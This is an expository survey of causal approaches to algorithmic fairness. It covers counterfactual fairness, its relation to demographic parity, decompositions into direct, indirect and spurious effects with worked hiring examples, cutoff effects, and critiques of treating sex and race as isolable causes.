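The second equation is hard to believe, since it implies that the best-performing women would have been the worst-performing men. But the truth could easily lie between the two equations. A woman's standing among women might carry over only partly to the standing she would have had as a man, and nobody can measure how much.

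Kusner and colleagues accept the point, writing that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and that developers should treat them as provisional conjectures. They also mention a companion method that enforces an approximate version of the criterion under several competing models at once. Level 1 predictors mostly avoid this problem, because a feature that the attribute doesn't influence stays the same whatever the equations are.

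Another response is to calculate a range of possible answers. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, start by finding the causal diagrams that are compatible with the data and discard any that conflict with expert knowledge. For each remaining diagram, their algorithm samples many causal models that could have produced the data and computes the fairness measure in each, which gives an interval. The method works for any categorical data and avoids assumptions such as all effects being linear. If the interval includes zero, though, the auditor still cannot say whether the criterion is violated.

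### Causes that the attribute does not influence

The criterion also leaves out spurious effects. In the earlier example, the lender's young applicants happen to come from a region where it refuses people of every age. If one of those applicants had been older, she would still have lived there and been refused. The lender therefore meets the criterion, although it refuses young people more often than older people.

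Kusner and colleagues also noticed that if a person's race is protected but their mother's race is not, a predictor may use the mother's race. They argued that the list of protected attributes would then be at fault, and that it should typically include the causes of each attribute on it, a condition called ancestral closure.

Plečko and Bareinboim consider this a very demanding requirement. In the COMPAS data, race is associated with both age and sex, but the data contain no common cause that could explain the association, so an analyst has nothing to add to the list. Rho and colleagues found a spurious effect in COMPAS scores that raised the scores of African-American defendants relative to others, and a test limited to the causal effects of race would not count it.

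Researchers disagree about whether the criterion requires ancestral closure. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, read it as an explicit requirement. Silva says it never was one, and takes responsibility for a confusing paragraph that grew out of a discussion with reviewers. In Silva's view, people decide what to protect, and the definition takes their list as given.

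Even with this clearer definition, a developer who protects only age may still base refusals on region. To prevent this, the developer has to know about region and have it in the data.

### Is it demographic parity under another name?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal machinery adds little. Their claim has two halves.

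A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if it depends only on background variables that are independent of the protected attribute. Its outputs are then independent of the attribute too, so every group gets the same distribution of outputs. Kusner and colleagues had already proved a version of this for cases where the attribute and features determine the background variables exactly. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for the Berkeley example, assuming no confounding. In that setting, counterfactual fairness has the same weakness that Simpson's paradox exposes in demographic parity.

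Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, but only in the special case. The implication fails if the predictor uses something that is associated with the attribute but not influenced by it. For example, the lender that refuses people by region is counterfactually fair but violates demographic parity. The implication also doesn't extend to variants of counterfactual fairness that exempt some causal pathways.

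Where it does apply, it is a useful check on the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter repeated the law-school experiment and tested whether predictions differed between four groups defined by race and sex. They found no sign of a difference for the Level 2 predictor (p = 0.95), but very strong evidence of one for Level 3 (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). The Level 3 model assumes that the leftover parts of grades and test scores are independent of race and sex. The test shows that they are not independent in these data, so at least that part of the model is wrong.

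The second half of the claim is that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. The proof uses the predictor's output as the background variable. Parity ensures that this variable is independent of the attribute, and a predictor that repeats it doesn't change when the attribute does. Rosenblatt and Witter state that the analyst must be free to choose the causal model, and they acknowledge earlier work showing that the result fails when the model is specified in advance.

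Silva replies that calling a number a background variable doesn't make it one. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each of two groups, and a predictor reports how many standard deviations a person is above or below their own group's average. The outputs then have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But if a person z standard deviations above her group's average had belonged to the other group, her counterfactual output would have mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the values a person would have in the two groups. The actual and counterfactual outputs are certain to match for everyone only if ρ = 1.

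The two salary equations are the extreme cases, with everyone keeping their relative position under the first (ρ = 1) and the positions reversed under the second (ρ = −1). Scoring employees by their performance relative to their own sex satisfies demographic parity under both equations, but is counterfactually fair only under the first. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction in effect assumes that ρ = 1, a causal claim that no data can confirm.

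So critics object to the uncertainty about individual counterfactuals, but that uncertainty also distinguishes the criterion from demographic parity. Silva is more convincing on whether the two are logically equivalent. But Rosenblatt and Witter make a good practical point that if a developer simply assumes people keep their relative position, an easy statistical adjustment will achieve the same result as a causal model. Their method gives each person the same rank in the whole population that they held in their group. On the law-school data, its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for their version of Level 2.

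Demographic parity alone does not determine how a predictor treats individuals. Both methods satisfied parity, yet they ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter regard such differences in ranking within a group as a defect of the causal methods. Silva replies that unstable rankings are expected because the available features predict first-year averages poorly.

Even after Silva's reply, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the equivalence as an established result and gives it as one reason for rejecting counterfactual fairness.

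### When a group measure does coincide with it

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) ask the narrower question of which group measure, if any, is equivalent to counterfactual fairness for a given causal diagram. They make three assumptions.

- The protected attribute has no causes in the diagram.
- No effects cancel exactly, a condition called faithfulness.
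- The link between attribute and label is "purely spurious". This means that once we know a person's attribute, the only features that help predict the label are those the attribute doesn't influence.

They then find a different answer for each of three sources of bias.

When there is measurement error, a fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. Suppose race affects whether the police report a crime, but not whether someone commits it. A fair predictor uses only features that race does not influence. Nothing else links those features to race in this case, so the predictor's outputs have the same distribution in every racial group.

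**Selection on the label** leads to equalized odds. Suppose a medical data set includes only people who had lab tests, and both illness and social status make testing more likely. Being tested is a collider, so illness and status become associated in the data. Features that status does not influence are then associated with status only through illness, and comparing people with the same diagnosis removes that association.

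Selection on the features leads to calibration, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same rate of the outcome in each group. Such selection could happen if a bank's records cover only people who chose that bank, and the choice depended on both their finances and their group.

Anthis and Veitch tested these results on an income data set. They added an artificial protected attribute, introduced each kind of bias in turn and trained a counterfactually fair predictor. The table shows the remaining gap between groups on each measure.

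| Gap measured by | Labels with errors | Data selected on the label | Data selected on the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | under 0.001 | 0.132 | 0.143 |
| Equalized odds | 0.091 | 0.002 | 0.079 |
| Calibration | 0.816 | 0.223 | 0.004 |

For each kind of bias, the gap is close to zero on the predicted measure and much larger on the other two. The researchers created the biases themselves, so the table confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real data meet the assumptions.

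These findings are compatible with Silva's counterexample because they rest on the assumption that no effects cancel. The predictor in that example satisfies demographic parity only because it subtracts each group's average, which exactly offsets the attribute's influence on the feature. Anthis and Veitch suggest enforcing the corresponding group measure to achieve counterfactual fairness, but a developer who adjusts a predictor until the groups match may create the kind of cancellation that the theorem's assumption excludes.

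Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a stricter group measure under certain assumptions. In their main example, a student's coursework depends on ability, sex and chance events such as a distracting neighbour. They assume that ability is independent of sex and can be worked out exactly from coursework and sex. They also redraw the chance events when computing a counterfactual, so a student's bad luck does not carry over into it. Under these conditions, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when men and women of the same ability get the same distribution of predictions.

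This is conditional parity, with ability as the stratum. It is stricter than demographic parity. Suppose half the men and half the women have high ability, and a college admits 80% of the high-ability men, 20% of the other men, and 50% of all women at each level of ability. The college satisfies demographic parity because it admits half of each sex, but it violates conditional parity at both levels of ability.

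Redrawing the chance events avoids having to know the correlation but changes the question. The comparison is now between groups of equally able students, rather than between one student's actual result and what that student would have got. It also requires grouping students by ability, which schools don't record. Generali Lince and colleagues take the formula for recovering ability as known, but in practice a developer would have to estimate it using a causal model.

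## The view that each causal pathway should be judged separately

Many people would object to a university that lowers women's scores because of their sex, but not to one where women prefer to apply to more competitive departments. Both universities violate demographic parity and the basic form of counterfactual fairness. On the pathway view, a gap in admission rates is a reason to look for its cause. Calling the gap unfair requires tracing it to a causal pathway and giving a reason to object to that pathway.

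Plečko and Bareinboim point out that anti-discrimination law in the United States draws a similar line. Disparate treatment doctrine forbids employers to use the protected attribute itself, so it targets direct effects. Disparate impact doctrine also covers neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group, but an employer can defend such a practice by showing that the business needs it. That defence concerns a particular causal pathway, so a court cannot assess it from the size of the gap between groups alone.

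### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) starts from a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same".

To turn this into a formula, code men as 0 and women as 1, and let W stand for qualifications. Ŷ(a) is the decision a person would get if their sex were a, and W(a) is the qualifications they would then have. The natural direct effect is

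NDE = E[Ŷ(1, W(0))] − E[Ŷ(0)],

where E is the average over the population. In the first term, the employer treats everyone as a woman, but each person keeps the qualifications they would have had as a man. In the second term, everyone is a man in both respects. Pearl reads the difference as the change in men's hiring rate if employers handled men's applications as though women had sent them.

The natural indirect effect does the reverse:

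NIE = E[Ŷ(0, W(1))] − E[Ŷ(0)].

Here the employer treats everyone as a man in both terms, but in the first term each person has the qualifications they would have had as a woman. Pearl suggests using the natural indirect effect to predict how large a sex difference would remain if a new law forbade employers to ask about sex. If nothing else in an application reveals sex, any remaining difference must come through qualifications, so its size can be predicted before the law takes effect.

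The controlled direct effect is simpler. It gives everyone the same fixed value w of the mediator:

CDE(w) = E[Ŷ(1, w)] − E[Ŷ(0, w)].

Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If doctors give him aspirin either way, the drug cures him, so the controlled direct effect is a cure. The natural direct effect holds his aspirin at the level he would take without the drug. He would take none, so the drug does nothing and the effect is zero. The controlled effect is the right one for deciding whether to prescribe aspirin to everybody. A manufacturer would use the natural effect to find out whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches.

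The indirect effect has no controlled version, because no variable can be held fixed to block the direct path. Holding the mediators fixed blocks the indirect paths instead.

The same patient's case shows why these decompositions contain minus signs. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing for his disease. The drug's total effect is a cure, yet its natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, because neither the drug nor the aspirin works without the other. For the two effects to add up to the total, one of them has to be measured from the treated state. If the treated patient stops taking aspirin, he loses the cure, so this reversed indirect effect is −1. The total effect is the direct effect minus the reversed indirect effect, or 0 − (−1) = 1.

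Some authors avoid the minus sign by redefining the indirect effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses E[Ŷ(1, W(1))] − E[Ŷ(1, W(0))], which equals 1 for this patient, and mentions Pearl's version as an alternative. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland proposed this effect in 1992 as the "total indirect effect" and paired it with a "pure direct effect". Two studies can therefore report different natural indirect effects for the same data without either being wrong.

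### Accounting for the whole gap

Natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of the attribute, which may be only part of the gap between groups. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) show how large the rest of the gap can be with the example of a company that hires people purely for their education. In their example, education makes people less religious, and believers tend to live near places of worship. Neither religion nor location affects the hiring decision, but in the simulated data the company hires every non-believer and no believers.

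A rejected applicant sues, and an expert witness runs the standard causal tests on 5,000 simulated cases. The total effect of religion is −0.014, the natural direct effect is 0.015, the natural indirect effect is 0.02 and the controlled direct effect is 0. All of these are zero apart from sampling noise. (Another measure, "quantitative input influence", comes out at −0.33, though the paper describes it as finding nothing too.)

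The zeros are correct, because changing an applicant's religion would not have changed the decision, but they leave a gap of 100 percentage points unexplained. Zhang and Bareinboim add a measure of the spurious effect, which is −1 and accounts for the entire gap. They call this route "spurious discrimination". Some people will not accept that label here, because the company can say that it needs educated staff. If the common cause were the applicant's district instead of education, the diagram would have the same shape, but the company's defence would be much weaker.

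Their decomposition uses direct and indirect effects calculated within one group, not across the whole population. With men as group 0 and women as group 1, it is

gap = DE − IE − SE,

where

DE = P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0),

IE = P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0),

SE = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The formula measures the direct effect from men to women. It subtracts the indirect and spurious effects because it measures them in the opposite direction, from women to men. Two of the terms cancel, leaving the women's rate minus the men's rate, so the formula holds whatever form the underlying equations take.

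This approach uses the standard fairness model, a causal diagram with slots for the attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome. An analyst only has to sort the variables into these slots and can ignore how variables within a slot affect one another. In the Berkeley admissions example, department is a mediator and the confounder slot is empty.

Zhang and Bareinboim note that the template fits any data on the four groups of variables, because it does not require any of them to be independent. This makes it easy to use but impossible to refute from the records alone. The analyst needs other grounds to defend how the variables are sorted into groups and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes beyond those the template allows. If both are right, ordinary records are enough to compute all three effects.

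### A 26-point gap, step by step

Suppose 60% of the women who apply to a firm are older, compared with 40% of the men. Sex does not influence age, but some outside source links the two. Half of the women and a fifth of the men have a career gap, whatever their age. The firm rejects applicants with probability

0.1 + 0.1 (if a woman) + 0.4 (if there is a career gap) + 0.2 (if older).

It rejects 52% of women (10 + 10 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.6 × 20) and 26% of men (10 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.4 × 20). We can get from the men's rate to the women's in three steps.

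| Applicants | Treated as | Career gaps | Ages | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men as they are | Men | Men's | Men's | 26% |
| Men, if the firm treated them as women | Women | Men's | Men's | 36% |
| Men, if they had been women | Women | Women's | Men's | 48% |
| Women as they are | Women | Women's | Women's | 52% |

The first step adds 10 points, the direct effect. The second adds 12 points through career gaps, and the third adds 4 points because the women are older. In the formula, DE = 36 − 26 = 10, IE = 36 − 48 = −12 and SE = 48 − 52 = −4, so the gap is DE − IE − SE = 10 + 12 + 4 = 26.

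If the firm stopped considering sex, the gap would fall to 16 points. That remedy would do even less in one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, where the gap is 35 points, of which about 7 are direct, 5 indirect and 23 spurious. Removing all direct discrimination there would leave a gap of about 28 points.

The split is less clear-cut when sex and career gaps interact. Suppose the firm replaces its general penalty for women with a 30-point increase in the rejection rate for women who have a career gap. It now rejects 57% of women and still rejects 26% of men. The controlled direct effect is 0 for applicants without a career gap and 30 points for those with one. The natural direct effect depends on whether we use the frequency of career gaps among men or among women.

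| Part of the 31-point gap | Starting from men | Starting from women |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 15 |
| Indirect | 21 | 12 |
| Spurious | 4 | 4 |

If the firm scored men as it scores women, the fifth of men with career gaps would each lose 30 points, lowering the average for men by 6. If it scored women as it scores men, the half of women with career gaps would each gain 30 points, raising the average for women by 15. The two figures differ by 9 points because more women than men have career gaps, which lower women's scores only because the firm penalises women for them. Zhang and Bareinboim give a formula for each direction, and both are valid. In a dispute, the firm would presumably quote the 6 and the applicants the 15, so an auditor should say which direction a figure refers to.

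### Averages that hide discrimination

A non-zero direct effect proves that the attribute affects the decision directly, provided the diagram is right, but a zero effect proves little. Plečko and Bareinboim demonstrate this with the example of a start-up that considers applicants' sex, age and whether they have a PhD. A PhD, which 30% of applicants have, adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of being hired. Being a man adds 20 points for younger applicants and subtracts 20 for older ones, so the direct effects of sex can cancel out on average.

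| Share hired | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5% | 25% |
| Older | 25% | 5% |

Half of all applicants are younger, so the natural direct effect is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. Yet the start-up takes sex into account for every applicant. A larger sample would not reveal this, because the true average is zero.

Calculating the effect for women only, as in the three-way decomposition, helps a little. Women in this model are younger than men on average, with about 59% in the younger group, so the penalties no longer cancel exactly. Women are 3.6 points less likely to be hired than if the start-up had treated them as men. Calculating the effect within each age group reveals the full 20 points in both. Under the standard fairness model, holding the confounders fixed also removes the spurious effect, so any remaining gap within an age group must come from direct or indirect effects.

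Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if it detects everything the other detects. By this standard, effects within groups defined by the confounders are more powerful measures than averages over everybody, and effects on single individuals are more powerful than both. But individual effects depend on equations that data cannot determine, so in practice an auditor has to stop at some level of detail short of the individual.

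Measuring the effect within a narrower group can also help the defence. In a second version of the example, the start-up gives men a 10-point advantage unless they have at least 20 years of education. The average direct effect is about 9 points. The company replies that it mostly cares about highly educated applicants, and the effect is zero among those with more than 20 years of education. This is a good answer to a complaint from someone in that group, but not to complaints from the other women who applied.

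### Resolving variables and proxies

The three-way split groups all mediators together, but a lender may have a good reason to consider income and none to consider a first name, even though race can influence both. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, by Kilbertus and colleagues, proposes two labels for such variables. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as choice of department at Berkeley. A proxy is one that the attribute influences but that we think should not affect the prediction, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home.

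The labels "resolving variable" and "proxy" go with different defaults. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic's viewpoint, every directed path from the attribute to the output is a problem unless a resolving variable blocks it, and an unblocked path is called "unresolved discrimination". On the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it goes through a proxy. If race influences someone's education, education influences a loan decision, and nobody has labelled education, the skeptic objects to the path until the lender makes the case that education is a resolving variable. The benevolent auditor accepts the path until a critic makes the case that education is a proxy.

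With no resolving variables, the skeptic's rule forbids all directed paths, which makes it a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the only resolving variable is the true outcome, such as repayment, the rule is a causal counterpart of equalized odds.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that tests based on the joint distribution of the recorded variables cannot, in general, detect unresolved discrimination. They use Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, which produce identical data. If wealth is a resolving variable, the score based on wealth is acceptable, but the score that includes a bonus or penalty for group membership is not.

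Removing the influence of a proxy may require using it. Suppose race (A) influences both the average house price in an applicant's district (P) and the applicant's savings (F), and house prices also influence savings:

F = bA + cP + other causes.

A lender computes a score Ŷ = λF + μP. If we could set P directly, each extra unit would change the score by μ + λc, once through the score's own P term and once through savings. The lender can make this zero by choosing μ = −λc, which gives

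Ŷ = λ(F − cP).

The score subtracts the contribution of house prices to savings. Race can still affect the score through the term bA, which the benevolent viewpoint allows. A lender cannot estimate c correctly by regressing savings on house prices alone, because race influences both, and the estimate would include part of race's own effect on savings.

The skeptic needs even more information. Suppose income replaces house prices and counts as a resolving variable. The lender wants to keep the part of savings that reflects income and remove the part that comes from race by other routes. It can do this by subtracting λbA from the score, but only if it has data on race. Otherwise the obvious solution is to ignore savings, which also discards the acceptable part.

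### Path-specific fairness

An analyst can also label whole paths instead of variables. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) use an example in which race affects a loan decision along three paths. They treat the direct path as direct discrimination, the path through the applicant's postal code as indirect discrimination, and the path through income as justified.

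To measure the effect along a chosen set of paths, we change the attribute on those paths only. For the postal-code path, we change the applicant's district to what it would have been if they were of another race. Their income stays the same, and the bank still responds to their actual race. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the approval rate. The natural direct effect is the special case where the only chosen path is the direct arrow. As with natural effects, the effects along two sets of paths need not add up to the effect along both together.

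Zhang and colleagues judged causal pathways separately in two sets of census records, treating marital status as a variable that cannot justify a difference between the sexes. They counted an effect as discrimination if it exceeded 5 points, a threshold they took from Britain's 1975 sex-discrimination legislation.

| Effect of being male | Direct | Through marital status |
|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult data) | 2.5 points | 17.5 points |
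| Higher-status occupation (Dutch census) | 22.0 points | 0.1 points |

A single measure of the gap would have hidden this contrast. But the figures depend heavily on the diagrams, which an algorithm inferred from the data after the researchers specified a rough time order. The researchers also assumed that sex has no causes in the diagram and no common cause with the outcome, so they had no spurious effect to separate out. "Direct" only means that an effect bypasses the recorded mediators. A more detailed census might have shown that some of the 22 points pass through choice of training, for example.

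The researchers then tried to remove the discrimination from the Adult data. Their algorithm makes the smallest changes to the probability of a high income, for each combination of its causes, that bring every forbidden effect within 5 points of zero. It then generates new data from the altered model. Classifiers trained on the new data had a direct effect of 2.3 points and an indirect effect of about 4 points.

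Two older methods did worse. One altered the other features so that they no longer revealed a person's sex. This reduced the indirect effect in the training data to 5 points, but it was back to about 17 points in the classifiers' predictions. The other, local massaging, from Žliobaitė and colleagues, produced predictions with an indirect effect of 27 points against women and a direct effect of 12 points against men. Checking the training data is therefore not enough, because a classifier trained on apparently fair data can still make unfair predictions.

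Other researchers have built the idea into the learning process. Nabi and Shpitser, in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), fit a model under the constraint that effects along forbidden paths stay within set limits. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) applies the idea to individuals, defining a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different along the forbidden paths only.

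Judging each pathway separately offers a way to resolve Silva's dispute with Plečko and Bareinboim over the start-up that pays men 1 unit more than women for the same performance. If performance is a legitimate reason for a difference in pay, only the direct path is forbidden, and the women's salaries are unfair even though the total effect of sex is zero. We also don't have to guess how a woman would have performed as a man, because we hold her performance fixed. We do have to guess if the path through performance is forbidden too.

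### How a cutoff adds disparity

Many classifiers compute a score, such as a probability, and then apply a cutoff. The decisions can be less fair than the score, even if a developer has checked the score along every causal path, because a cutoff can widen small differences. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. It trains software on these decisions, and the best possible score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a cutoff of 0.5, the software hires every man and no women, so a 2-point gap becomes a 100-point gap.

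They call the difference between the final decision and the score the margin complement:

M = Ŷ − S,

where S is the score and Ŷ is 1 if the score reaches the cutoff and 0 otherwise. It is 0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, which accounts for the other 98 points.

The decision Ŷ is the sum of the score S and the margin complement M, so each direct, indirect or spurious effect on the decision is the sum of the corresponding effects on S and M. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under the standard fairness model, the attribute has the same three effects on the best possible score as on the recorded outcome. The disparity along each pathway therefore has a part that comes from the data and a part that the cutoff adds.

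The firm with the 26-point gap illustrates both parts. Suppose it trains software to predict its own past rejections, the software learns the probabilities perfectly, and the firm then rejects everyone who scores above a cutoff.

| Part of the gap | In the score | Cutoff at 45% | Cutoff at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Indirect | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Spurious | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 30 | 60 |

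With a cutoff at 45%, the software rejects everyone with a career gap and nobody else. Sex and age no longer affect the decision directly, but the effect through career gaps more than doubles. With a cutoff at 35%, the software also rejects older women without career gaps, whose score is 40%, but accepts the equivalent men, whose score is 30%. The disparity now grows along all three routes. Both cutoffs use the same score, so auditors could not have predicted either result from the score alone.

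Real data show similar effects. *Mind the Gap* analyses intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, using a score that predicts which patients will die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days. The half of patients with the highest scores would remain in the most acute unit. Black patients were less likely than White patients to be selected along the direct route, but more likely along the indirect and spurious routes. The cutoff increased the difference along all three. It also had a marked effect along all three routes in the COMPAS data.

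This complicates the defence of business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish a weak form of the defence from a strong one. Under the weak form, an acceptable route may carry as much disparity into the score as it carries into the recorded outcome, but the cutoff may not add any. The strong form also permits whatever the cutoff adds. On an unacceptable route, the effects on the score and on the margin complement must both be zero. The firm with the 45% cutoff would fail this test for the direct route, even though its decisions ignore sex, because the score contains a 10-point effect that the cutoff cancels. For career gaps, the weak form would excuse 12 of the 30 points, and the firm would need the strong form to excuse the other 18.

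## The view that sex and race cannot be isolated as causes

To separate direct, indirect and spurious effects, an analyst draws sex or race as a single point with arrows leading out of it. Some critics object to giving either one its own point. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as applying to English instead of engineering, are part of what it means socially to be a woman or a man. If so, an analyst cannot change an applicant's sex without changing the rest of the diagram, and it becomes unclear what direct and indirect effects measure.

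### Modularity

A causal diagram stands for a set of equations, one for each variable that has a cause in the diagram. For Berkeley, with A for sex, W for department and Ŷ for the admission decision, these are

W = f(A) and Ŷ = g(A, W),

leaving out background variables. Modularity is the assumption that we can change one equation without changing the others. The do() notation depends on it, because setting a variable means replacing its equation and leaving the rest alone. Direct and indirect effects depend on it too. The controlled direct effect of sex in the mathematics department, for example, involves sending every applicant there, which overrides f. The result describes the real university only if g stays the same when f is gone.

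Modularity can fail for ordinary causal reasons. Suppose an engineering department admits 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants, while an English department admits 20% of both. Only 10% of women apply to engineering, compared with 60% of men, so the university admits 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23% of women. If women applied to engineering as often as men and nothing else changed, the rate would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. But if the engineering department marks women down because few apply, and would stop if more did, the rate would be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. The 50% rate would still apply to a single woman who switched to engineering, because one applicant does not change a department's habits, but the 38% forecast would be wrong if women in general switched.

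An analyst could repair this model by adding women's share of applicants as another variable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the stronger claim that some of the arrows do not represent causes.

### Causes and constituents

They introduce the idea with religion. An arrow in a causal diagram should connect two things that exist separately, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. Catholicism does not exist apart from its beliefs and practices, so the diagram should not have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection or accepting papal infallibility. These beliefs and practices make Catholicism what it is, just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule without causing it. Philosophers call this a constitutive relation.

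Taken literally, the diagram has absurd consequences. Modularity implies that we could send every Catholic to synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects. Some Catholics never go to Mass, and an experimenter could describe one to an employer, but the employer would still think of Mass as a Catholic practice.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex and mathematics. More men than women apply to mathematics departments, and the people who judge applications associate the subject with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider such facts part of what sex is as a social status. Pearl had answered earlier critics of modularity by saying that an analyst can imagine halting any mechanism, even without a tool to do it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that halting part of a social category produces a different category, which may have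 different effects, just as removing a hydrogen ion from a water molecule produces a hydroxide ion.

The argument depends on the claim that a given feature is constitutive, but it includes no procedure for checking this. Attending Mass is an easy case because the Church requires it. Choice of department is harder, because if women took up engineering in large numbers, many people would say that women's choices had changed rather than the category "woman".

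### The same applicant, but male

The phrase "the same applicant, but male" can mean an identical application with a different entry for sex or, as in the toy model of Berkeley, the person she would have been as a man. The objection is strongest against the second meaning, because to work out which department she would have chosen as a man, an analyst has to treat sex and a boy's upbringing as separate things, and the critics deny that they are.

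Changing the entry on a form is clearly possible, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge the first meaning differently. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is unfair, but few people would consider this comparable to rejecting women. It would be comparable if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the direct effect of sex is discriminatory because of its supposed indirect effects, and that an analyst who removes these to isolate "sex itself" is left with a trait that has no more social meaning than earlobe shape.

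This explains why sex discrimination is worse than an odd personal dislike, but it does not show that the comparison fails to detect sex discrimination. If an officer accepts applications marked "male" and rejects identical ones marked "female", the officer is responding to the applicant's sex. We can establish this without including history or social meaning in the test.

### Discrimination as a moral judgement

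*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) criticises the idea that a decision is discriminatory if changing only the person's race would have changed the decision. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts, such as chivalry, that both describe and evaluate. To apply such a concept, people need to know how a society's categories work and have a view of what is fair.

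This is separate from an older objection by the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, whose slogan was "no causation without manipulation". On their account, a cause must be something that each person could either receive or not, as with a drug. Nobody can assign a new race to an adult, and almost everything else about the adult came after it. Kohler-Hausmann regards this as a practical difficulty that researchers can get around, and her own objection would stand even if people could change race. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up and a shopkeeper gave him a free newspaper. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that Murphy's apparent race made the difference, but argues that we recognise this as discrimination only because we know what being black or white means in the United States.

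Kohler-Hausmann also doubts that researchers can create two applicants who differ only in race. Suppose two testers, one black and one white, both list a high-school diploma. Because of segregation and the neglect of black schools, an employer may assume that the black tester's school was worse. If both diplomas come from the same mostly white school, the employer infers something different about each tester. Similarly, a man and a woman who wear identical skirts to interviews are not alike in the relevant way, because only the man is breaking a convention.

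Kohler-Hausmann still accepts such experiments as evidence. On this view, they are convincing because most people think applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment, whatever their race. Kohler-Hausmann therefore disagrees with causal analysts less in practice than in theory.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what someone has to believe about race to claim that "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Sceptics think races do not exist, so they cannot make the claim. Constructivists think history and power created races, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that race in this sense can vary on its own. That leaves the theory that race is a biological trait, which they consider scientifically outdated.

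They add that the answer depends on which alternative world we compare with ours. In that world, Nora might have the same school and grades, or her family might have lived somewhere else. They recommend that developers state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed and why.

The recommendation is sensible, but the criticism partly misdescribes counterfactual fairness. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe it as changing race while everything else about a person stays the same, whereas Kusner and colleagues' criterion recalculates every feature that race influences. Kasirzadeh and Smart also eliminate theories too quickly, since some defenders of causal tests accept that race is socially constructed.

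### Replacing race with a signal of race

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the decision maker instead of the applicant. The cause is then the race the decision maker perceives, and its effects begin at the moment of perception. An analyst can therefore hold the applicant's earlier schooling fixed, but not anything the perception might have affected.

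Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the importance of timing with a 2015 ruling on policing in Alamance County, North Carolina. An expert for the government had analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to see whether officers treated Latino drivers differently after stopping them. The judge objected that the analysis left out factors such as how drivers behaved towards the police. But officers may judge the same behaviour differently depending on the driver's ethnicity, so under Greiner and Rubin's approach, controlling for that judgement could hide the discrimination the expert was looking for.

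Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that this approach holds decision makers responsible only for what they do after they perceive someone's race, and leaves out all earlier disadvantages. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe the approach as the predominant view in research on causal inference. They warn that if courts equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination, studies of that effect could determine whether legal claims succeed.

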